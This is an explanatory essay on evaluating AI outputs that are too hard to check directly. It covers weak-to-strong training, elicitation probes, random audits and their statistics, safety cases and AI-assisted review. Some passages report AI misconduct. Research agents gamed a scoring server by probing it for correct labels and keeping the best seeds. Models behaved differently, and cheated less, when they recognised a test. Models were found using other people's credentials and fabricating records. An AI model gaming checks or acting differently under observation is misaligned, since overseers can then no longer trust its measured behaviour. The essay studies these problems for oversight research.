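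Training a policy against a reward model puts more pressure on the reward model than using it to select among existing solutions. Sun and colleagues also trained policies this way, with 7-billion-parameter models. In the runs labelled "all problems", only the process reward model scored the hard problems. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and iterative DPO repeatedly trains the policy on its own better and worse solutions.

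| Training data and method | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PPO on easy problems, checking answers only | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| PPO on all problems, with reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems, checking answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
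| Iterative DPO on easy problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO on all problems, with reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% |

The reward model did no visible harm under PPO, but it contributed little on hard problems. The percentages imply about 262 hard problems in the test set, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is about seven problems. All but two of those came from training on easy problems without the reward model. Under iterative DPO, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them to below its starting point, a loss of about eleven problems. A score of 15% on 262 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so these differences are only suggestive.

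Sun and colleagues also used correct answers to decide when to stop training. They kept the version of each policy that did best on a validation set containing problems from all five levels. A policy that began to exploit the reward model halfway through would therefore look better in the table than it was at the end of training. The company has no such validation set for long changes.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

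In the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, a small model stood in for a human supervisor. The researchers trained it on correct labels, then trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels for new examples, some of which were wrong. To find out what the student could have achieved, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its accuracy the ceiling.

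Their measure is the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{student}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}}-P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where each $P$ is accuracy against the correct answers. Suppose the small model gets 60% of comparisons right and the ceiling is 80%. A student with 70% has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 0.5. A student with 60% has learned nothing beyond its supervisor, and its PGR is 0.

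The share of the gap recovered depends on the baseline. Hase and colleagues point out that a strong model may beat its weak supervisor before any training. If the strong model in this example already gets 68% right when simply asked, the student's 70% is an improvement of 2 points out of a possible 12, or 17% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of about ten million. On 22 standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when the two models were closer in size.

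Reward modelling, which used the comparisons that trained ChatGPT's reward models, gave the poorest results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, a PGR of 0.1 means an accuracy of 62%, so a far more capable model would be only slightly more accurate than the supervisor that labelled its data. Burns and colleagues list the difference between reward modelling and the language tasks as an open question.

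Simple changes improved recovery, though each worked only in some settings. On the language tasks, one change was to add a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next, helped in chess but not in reward modelling. For reward modelling, training the student first to predict the text of the candidate answers, without preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points to recovery.

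The experiments also show a small failure that a developer would miss. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Finding the peak requires correct labels. Stopping there improved recovery in reward modelling by about 5 points, and combined with the extra text training it brought recovery to 30% to 40%.

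The effect of a wider capability gap between supervisor and student depends on the task. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that recovery on an image-recognition benchmark fell steadily as the capability gap widened. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike set a rough target of supervising models with up to 10,000 times the pretraining compute of a human-level model. He said weak-to-strong generalization alone might cover only a factor of ten, with the rest coming from AI assistance and from judging being easier than doing the task.

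Burns and colleagues measured how accurate the student reward models were but did not train a policy against them. Leike called the models' robustness to optimisation an important question that his team hadn't studied. Sun and colleagues partly answered this question, for reward models trained on correct labels for easy problems rather than flawed labels for hard ones. Their results were mixed, and they used correct answers to decide when to stop training.

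### Elicitation without human labels

If human labels on hard tasks are unreliable, a developer could try doing without them. Unsupervised elicitation tries to extract a pretrained model's own judgement using only unlabelled examples. One method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a claim such as "this change is safe to merge" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". It then looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that assigns probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to the two versions so as to minimise

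$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term penalises probabilities near 0.5, so 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other property that one version has and the other lacks. If a prompt mentions that a senior engineer approved the change, "what the senior engineer thinks" satisfies them just as well. CCS doesn't show which of these properties it has found.

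A newer method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels has worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests were too favourable. Standard datasets are usually balanced between true and false, contain only questions that have answers, and have no feature that stands out to the model more than truth. They built datasets without these advantages and tested a range of methods on two Llama 3.1 models. One method was an easy-to-hard probe, a linear classifier trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

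One challenge was a distracting feature. In one dataset, the task was to pick the correct solution to an arithmetic problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when the distraction was extra punctuation and less than 2 when it was a change of tense, perhaps because the model represents opinions more prominently than grammar. Distraction had a stronger effect with real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

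Another challenge was imbalance, because a company looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues used training sets of computer command sequences that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and measured how often each method scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. Although it was trained only to compare numbers and didn't use the command examples, it scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

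The last challenge mixed arithmetic with political questions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong arithmetic and middling scores to political claims. All the methods were about as confident about politics as about arithmetic. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the study published in March, reports that one method classified every politically liberal answer as correct. The company would face this problem with design questions, such as whether to split a program into separate services. If the reward model is equally sure about matters of taste and matters of fact, the company can't use its confidence to decide which verdicts to check.

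Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and combining unlabelled hard examples with labelled easy ones. Both sometimes helped, but no technique performed reliably well on any of the three challenges. They warn that an inadequate method may "remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

The study is not a close test of current reward models. It did not include weak-to-strong methods or methods that fine-tune the whole model, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. But its criticism of earlier benchmarks still applies. A method can match correct labels on a clean dataset because truth happens to be the most prominent pattern there.

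### Automated researchers

The best weak-to-strong scores so far come from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the performance gap recovered. Each agent could run experiments, share findings with the others and submit predictions for scoring. The supervisor and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to pick the better of two chat answers, as a reward model does. Burns and colleagues had their worst results on this task.

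Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. In five more days, and for about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97, which means the student was almost as accurate as one trained on correct labels. The team published several of the methods. One of these, which scored 0.93, finds a direction by CCS, trains mostly on examples where that direction agrees with the supervisor, and then adjusts the student until it gives the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. Much of the improvement therefore comes from consistency rather than from the supervisor's labels, and the distracting features that misled CCS in the study by Canavan and colleagues might mislead this method too.

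The scores should be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others extracted correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the entries where it caught such tricks, but nobody on the team had predicted them. Testing on data from a different source also failed to expose some shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because they worked on that data too.

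A better check is to apply a finished method to a new task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the results for its two best methods. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse, because it relied on the student's untrained judgements, which were poor for code.

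Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The method gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers think they may have elicited the larger model's preferences poorly, since they asked it only to choose between A and B without reasoning.

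These results weaken the earlier evidence that weak-to-strong reward modelling works poorly. They don't show whether the reward models would stay accurate if a policy were trained against them, because Wen and colleagues tested the models only on fixed pairs of answers.

### From staged experiments to real use

All these researchers used the correct answers for more than the final score. Burns and colleagues used them to refine their methods, and Sun and colleagues used them to choose when to stop. Even for the "unsupervised" probes, Canavan and colleagues needed correct labels to decide which end of a direction meant "true", and they picked the layer of the model where CCS worked best on arithmetic. The agents' whole search depended on a scoring server that held the answers.

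A method developed with such help then has to work on new tasks. Wen and colleagues tested this directly, and their transfers ranged from nearly complete recovery to harm. In every case, someone could check the outcome. If the company applied the second method to long code changes, the method could do harm without the company seeing anything unusual.

Using a small model in place of a human supervisor raises a different problem, because the effect of wrong labels depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose the company's reviewers skim long changes and label 30% of the pairs wrongly. If the errors are random, the reviewers still prefer the better change 70% of the time for every kind of pair, so the scores that best predict their labels also rank the changes correctly. With enough data, the reward model can become much more accurate than the reviewers. But if the reviewers mislabel 30% of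 pairs because they always miss distant faults, the scores that best predict their labels ignore distant faults. More data will then make the reward model reproduce the reviewers' mistakes more closely.

A small model's errors lie somewhere between these cases. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, and their early experiments suggested that students generalise better when errors are hard to imitate. Human errors are probably easier for a pretrained model to imitate than a small model's errors are, so Burns and colleagues think their results may be too optimistic. They suggest checking whether supervision by children around eight or nine years old gives similar results.

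The company could run a version of that experiment with adults. Reviewers can judge a pair of 400-line changes properly in about an hour. One group could label such pairs after a five-minute skim, while another read them in full before labelling them. The company could then train a reward model on the skimmed labels, which would contain its own reviewers' errors, and test it on the careful ones. This would show whether the reward model becomes more accurate than the hurried labels it was trained on, at least for faults that a careful reader can find.

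Pretraining may also make the experiments too easy. A model that answers a college physics question has probably read similar questions with their answers, so ten easy examples only have to make it use what it knows. It can't have read the answer to an unsolved scientific question. In one relevant test, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a student model that had learned about images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that the student didn't learn from labels. But the images had correct labels that people could check, and the student may have formed the right categories because the differences between them were visible.

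In most of the experiments, the hard task is also just a harder version of the easy one. A level 5 mathematics problem usually takes more steps than a level 2 problem, and each step may use a less familiar idea, but the solution is correct if every step is. A process reward model that can judge individual steps therefore has a good chance of judging longer solutions correctly. College chemistry likewise builds on high-school chemistry. Hase and colleagues accordingly say that their conclusion may not hold for questions where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels.

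A long code change is only partly like a long proof. A reward model trained on short changes could check a 20,000-line change in 100-line pieces, which should catch many local faults. But no single piece would show a distant fault such as the missing check on expired passwords. To recognise that fault, the reward model would have to detect that one part of the program relies on another. If it learned to do this in pretraining, the results of Hase and colleagues give some reason to hope that training on labels for short changes would lead it to use that ability on long ones. The results of Canavan and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, since the tidiness of the code may be far more prominent in the model's internal activity than a dependency between two distant files.

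## How much direct evaluation does a safety-critical use need, and what does it cost?

To find out whether its reward model recognises distant faults, the company can pay engineers to review some long changes in full and compare their verdicts with the model's scores. By the earlier estimate, comparing two such changes takes 50 hours, so reviewing one takes about 25. At $100 an hour, a review costs $2,500. The company can't afford thousands of training labels at that price, but it may need fewer reviews than that to find out how often the assistant fails.

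### Random audits

An audit directly evaluates a sample of outputs from actual use. If the sample is drawn at random, with every long change equally likely to be picked, the failure rates of audited and unaudited long changes differ only by chance, and the company can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. If engineers instead review only the long changes that look suspicious, or only those they have time for, the results describe only those changes.

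Leike described this approach in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* as looking at everything an AI system does "with some small independent probability". With this approach, step 4 of the "flying blind" argument no longer holds. The reward model has not improved and may still score long changes wrongly, but the company can now find that out.

Random audits work only if the company selects changes after the assistant has finished them, so that selection can't influence what the assistant writes. No category can be exempt, including the longest changes, which reviewers would most like to skip. The results apply only to the period the sample came from. After the company retrains the assistant, or when customers bring new kinds of request, the count of audited changes restarts from zero.

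### What a clean record proves

Suppose the company audits $n$ changes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were $r$, the probability of such a clean record would be $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the company finds no failures in $n$ checks, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of samples of that size. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

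| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean checks needed | Cost at $100 a check | Cost at $2,500 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $30,000 | $750,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $300,000 | $7.5 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $3 million | $75 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | $300 million | $7.5 billion |

Many companies could afford enough direct evaluation to establish that a system's failure rate is below 1%, but a system that produces a million outputs a year could meet that limit and still fail nearly 10,000 times.

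A system also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing every check. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it passes all 300 checks only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it passes them all 74% of the time. If one failure turns up, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so the company needs about 475 checks instead of 300 to support the same 1% claim. The company should also set the number of checks in advance, because a team that keeps adding checks until the figures look good will sometimes approve a system that should have failed.

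The rule holds only if reviewers notice every failure. Evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in an experiment by Saunders and others, cited by Casper and colleagues. If reviewers catch a share $s$ of failures, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$, so reviewers who catch half need 600 checks with no failures found for a 1% limit. The company can estimate $s$ by planting faults and counting how many reviewers find, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. AI assistance might raise $s$ or make each check cheaper.

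### How many outputs to audit

The rule of three tells us how many checks a claim about the failure rate requires, but not how many are worth paying for. A simple, illustrative model compares the cost of audits with the damage they prevent. The system produces $N$ outputs, and the company audits each one with probability $p$ before using it, at a cost of $c$ per audit. Each uncaught failure causes damage $D$, and the company stops using the system as soon as an audit catches a failure.

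Each failure has probability $p$ of landing in the audit. The number that escape before the first catch therefore averages $(1-p)/p$, which is nine if the company audits 10% of outputs. The total cost is approximately

$$cpN + D\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Raising $p$ increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, $cN - D/p^2$, equals zero, which gives

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{D}{cN}},$$

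or $p=1$ if the formula gives more than 1. The next table uses a million outputs and a cost of $50 per check.

| Damage per missed failure | Best audit rate | Failures missed before the first catch | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.4% | 70 | $1.4 million |
| $1 million | 14% | 6 | $13 million |
| $10 million | 45% | 1.2 | $35 million |
| $50 million or more | 100% | 0 | $50 million |

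In the first row, the company spends about $707,000 on checks and expects about $697,000 of damage. The best number of checks grows with the square root of the damage per failure, so a hundred times more damage calls for only ten times as many checks. Once a single failure costs as much as checking every output, which is $50 million here, the best policy is to check them all. That threshold is lower when there are fewer outputs, because checking all of them costs less.

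The case for checking every output is stronger when a failure could do irreversible damage. Random audits limit harm by letting the company learn from a failure and stop, but that doesn't help if the failure that gets through can't be undone. If fully checking every output costs more than the outputs are worth, the company shouldn't use the system for that purpose.

Suppose the assistant writes 2,000 long changes a year for the company, each review costs $2,500 and a missed security hole costs $100,000. The best review rate is then 14%, or about 283 reviews a year for $707,000. If none of the 283 reviews found a failure, they would also support an upper limit of about 1.1% on the failure rate. If engineers could make every change easy to undo and so cut the damage from a missed hole to $10,000, the best review rate would fall to 4.5%, or about 90 reviews a year.

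The model assumes that all failures do equal damage, that reviewers catch every failure in the outputs they audit, and that stopping has no downside. It also assumes that reviewers give their verdicts immediately. A system that produces a million outputs a year produces about 19,000 in a week, so with a failure rate of 0.1%, a one-week delay in reviewing lets through about 19 more failures.

Failures also have to be frequent enough for an audit to catch one. Suppose only 20 of the million outputs are failures, each doing $10,000 of damage. Auditing 1.4% of the outputs has a 75% chance of missing all 20. On average the audits prevent about $27,000 of damage, but they can cost over $700,000. The formula overstates the damage here because it counts 70 escaped failures when only 20 exist.

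If failures are common, however, the formula overstates the cost of checking, since the company can stop auditing when it stops using the system. Both terms are therefore upper limits, and the formula finds the audit rate with the lowest combined limit. A company that can vary the rate could do better by checking heavily at first. Reviewing all of the first 3,000 outputs would cost $150,000 and, if the failure rate is 0.1%, would have a 95% chance of catching a failure before any gets through.

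### Stretching the labels with scores nobody trusts

An unreliable reward model can still make audits more informative. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, combine predictions for many outputs with correct labels for a few. Let $f$ be the predicted probability that an output is a failure, and let $y$ be the expert's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With $N$ outputs in use and $n$ random audits, the estimated failure rate is

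$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_i\big).$$

The first part is the average prediction across all outputs. The second corrects it by the average error that the experts found. (A reward model's raw score isn't a probability, so the company would first have to convert it into one, but the conversion doesn't have to be accurate.)

Suppose the predicted failure rate averages 2% over all long changes and 2.5% over the 400 that engineers audit, and the engineers find that 5% of those 400 are failures. The audited changes were predicted to be slightly riskier than average, so the estimate is $2+(5-2.5)=4.5$%, not 5%. Even if the predictions were nonsense, the correction would cancel their errors on average, so the method doesn't require trusting the reward model. It does require auditing a random sample of long changes, because a correction calculated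 from short changes would remove the reward model's errors on short changes and leave those on long ones.

An audit needs fewer labels when the predictions are better. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of weak predictions. When unaudited outputs far outnumber audited ones, the method needs about $1-\rho^2$ times as many labels as an ordinary audit for the same precision, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and verdicts. A correlation of 0.86 would save 74% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.5, roughly what the essay scorer trained on fragments achieved, would save 25%.

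Savings tend to be smaller when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of changes are failures, and the reward model flags 2% of changes, including half of the failures. The correlation between flags and failures is then only about 0.34, which saves 12% of reviews. The company would save more by using the flags to decide what to audit. If it used 11% of its reviews on the flagged changes and weighted the results to correct for oversampling them, it would need about 38% fewer reviews than without the flags. It would still need to sample unflagged changes with a known probability, since they contain the other half of the failures.

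These methods are most useful for estimating an average or the rate of a fairly common failure. Their usual confidence intervals rely on approximations that become unreliable when few or no failures turn up in an audit, so these methods don't remove the need for the large samples implied by the rule of three.

### Training with scarce expert feedback

Experts' verdicts can also improve the reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks where experts can judge a model's outputs, but not as fast as the model produces them. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a proposed research project. Larger Claude models stood in for the experts, writing a detailed critique and a score for each output they judged. The policy and the reward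 model started from the same language model.

Training without expert feedback overoptimised within a few hundred steps. Even when the researchers used the expert to find the best stopping point, this training produced only 8% of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores produced for stories, and 39% for research plans.

Ye and Benton then repeatedly trained the policy, asked the expert to judge its latest outputs, and updated the reward model with the critiques. On stories, fine-tuning the reward model this way recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. On research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with ten times fewer. Putting the expert's guidance into the reward model's prompt took even fewer judgements, but recovered at most about 35% of the improvement on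 either task. On research plans, this did no better than the reward model without expert guidance.

The critiques were more useful than the scores. On stories, a reward model that learned only from the expert's scores allowed overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, but further training removed it again.

The story run with prompt-based updates used about 3,000 expert judgements, which would cost $300,000 at $100 each, compared with about $15 million for direct training. Most of the judgements in the prompt-based runs were used to check whether quality had fallen. The expert judged 100 outputs after every 50 training steps, because Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse. They also tracked how well the reward model's scores correlated with the expert's, but a clean estimate took about 1,000 judgements,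 and quality sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive.

This is encouraging for the company because its engineers can judge long changes, just not many of them. However, a language model stood in for the expert, the study covered two tasks, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. They also measured average quality. A batch of 100 outputs can reveal a fall in the average, but even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

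### Why testing can't certify very low failure rates

Safety engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

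They also examined a popular workaround, in which several teams write separate versions of a program. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion uses. But showing that the failures are independent at that level requires about as much testing as before. In an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict. If the company relied on a reward model, a rubric grader and an AI reviewer that had all learned from similar data, it would face the same problem and couldn't simply multiply their error rates.

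Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. They found that if an observer starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate, and a system then runs for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again is only about one half. A version for separate outputs treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. After $n$ clean checks, the probability that the next $m$ outputs contain no failure is

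$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 300 clean audits, the chance that all outputs are sound is about 50% for the next 300 and 0.03% for the next million. Raising the chance for the next million to 99% would take about 99 million clean audits.

Someone with good prior reasons to expect reliability could justify a higher figure. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including formal proof, redundant designs and experience with similar systems, but did not think any of them could fill a gap this large. So a developer that needs extremely low failure rates has to check every output or ensure that failures do little harm.

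### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

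卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the proposed review. A second team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, including deployment.

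A safety case requires developers to state what their evidence supports, though it doesn't make that evidence easier to gather. The coding company could claim that fewer than 1% of long changes contain serious faults, based on 300 clean audits, and argue separately that engineers can undo any change within an hour. A dissenting reviewer might accept the first claim but reject the second, because undoing a change doesn't recover stolen passwords.

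Such a case should include evidence from real use because tests before deployment can miss whole kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on the failures it had seen, and then restored limited access.

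### When a model expects a check

The calculations above assume that a model behaves the same whether or not anyone checks its work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested this by comparing six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures comparing a test of whether models respect warnings with real cases from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

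The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling models about the evaluation made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong objective moved their results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones. In this study the models looked less safe in tests than they were in use, but tests can also make models look safer than they are.

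A small experiment suggests how large that error could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the task was an obvious trap. But if the company's assistant responded similarly to audits, 300 audits would estimate the 7% rate fairly precisely without providing any information about the 34% rate.

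Models from several developers can recognise tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI documentation that describes GPT-6.2 Astra as showing more signs of this ability than GPT-6 Astra. Realistic tests help only up to a point. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

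Random audits of real work are less exposed to this problem, because there is no artificial environment to recognise and reviewers select the work after the assistant has finished it. Audits still become predictable if reviewers never pick the longest changes or never work at weekends. Training the assistant on the verdicts creates another risk, because it also rewards faults that reviewers overlook. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of failures, which would make a clean record less informative. The company could keep some audits out of training, but those reviewers may also miss faults that the assistant has learned to hide.

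Random audits are also weak against a model that behaves well almost all the time and fails only when the stakes are high. If it writes one harmful change in a million, auditing 1.4% of changes has a 98.6% chance of missing it. Targeted searches suit such cases better. OpenAI uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to look for failures, and Infobae reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) explains, the results depend on the searchers' access and resources and don't show how often such failures happen in real use.

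## Can AI assistance make hard outputs cheap enough to evaluate?

Auditing long code changes is expensive because an engineer needs about 25 hours to review each one. If an AI assistant cut that to two hours without making the engineer miss more faults, a review would cost $200 instead of $2,500, and the company could afford twelve times as many. Researchers call this kind of help scalable oversight. It lets people keep judging the outputs in use, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a reward model trained on easier work to rank the hard work correctly.

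### Recursive reward modelling, level by level

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which extends reward modelling to tasks that people can't judge alone. A developer first trains a model on a task that people can judge. People then use this model's help to judge a harder task, and their verdicts train the next model, which helps them judge an even harder one.

| Model | What it does | How a reviewer judges it |
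|---|---|---|
| A1 | Explains what a short passage of code does and assumes | Reads the passage, which takes a few minutes |
| A2 | Lists the other places in the program that a passage relies on | Looks up each place, using A1's explanations |
| A3 | Writes 20,000-line changes | Follows A2's lists through the change and uses A1 to understand each place |

In the expired-password example, A2 should report that one edit removes the check and relies on another file to perform it. The reviewer can then compare the two passages and see the fault within minutes. The verdict applies to a real 20,000-line change, so a reward model trained on such verdicts would no longer be outside its training data when it scores long changes.

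Leike and colleagues compare the procedure to formal logic. In ordinary reward modelling, the policy looks for an output $x$ that a person would approve, which they write as $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$. An assistant turns this into

$$\exists x\,\forall y.\;\varphi(x,y),$$

which here means a code change $x$ that survives every criticism $y$. The person only has to judge one criticism at a time, because the assistant searches for the most damaging one. Each further level adds another quantifier, and with enough of them a formula can express almost any mathematical statement. But the analogy assumes that the assistant finds a damaging criticism whenever there is one.

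The questions put to the assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody asks whether engineers can undo a change, A3 may learn to write irreversible changes. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose the list of questions and another look for omissions. They left open whether a weaker assistant's mistakes grow from level to level or whether training can reduce them.

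### Is judging easier than producing?

Recursive reward modelling depends on evaluation being easier than generation. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike offers evidence from several fields. Most computer scientists believe many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones that they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it.

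His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about twelve. Yet when two committees assessed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5%, so the 77% is less impressive than it sounds. The committees could also agree and both be wrong, since reviewers who share a blind spot will agree about the papers that exploit it.

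Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a photograph of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of data contains one is very hard. Outputs designed to deceive may also be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it themselves may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. Leike and colleagues add yes-or-no questions, where guessing an answer takes no effort but checking it may take a lot. They think asking for an explanation makes evaluation the easier task again, because an explanation is usually easier to judge than to write.

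Long code changes probably fit the rule, since reviewing 20,000 lines takes less work than writing them well. But the work saved is mostly in confirming a fault that someone has already pointed out, because a reviewer has to search the whole change to confirm that it has no serious faults.

### Planting a flaw and running a trial

Researchers can plant flaws in outputs to test an assistant, just as they can to test a reward model. Leike describes giving people different kinds of help and measuring how accurately and quickly they judge the original and altered versions of an output. The people and the model stay the same, so any difference comes from the help.

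The company could plant one distant fault in each of 200 long changes and randomly assign half to reviewers who have the assistant. At two hours per change, the trial would take 400 hours and cost $40,000. If unaided reviewers find 27% of the faults and assisted ones find 45%, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. The company should also include some unaltered changes, because an assistant that flags everything would find every planted fault.

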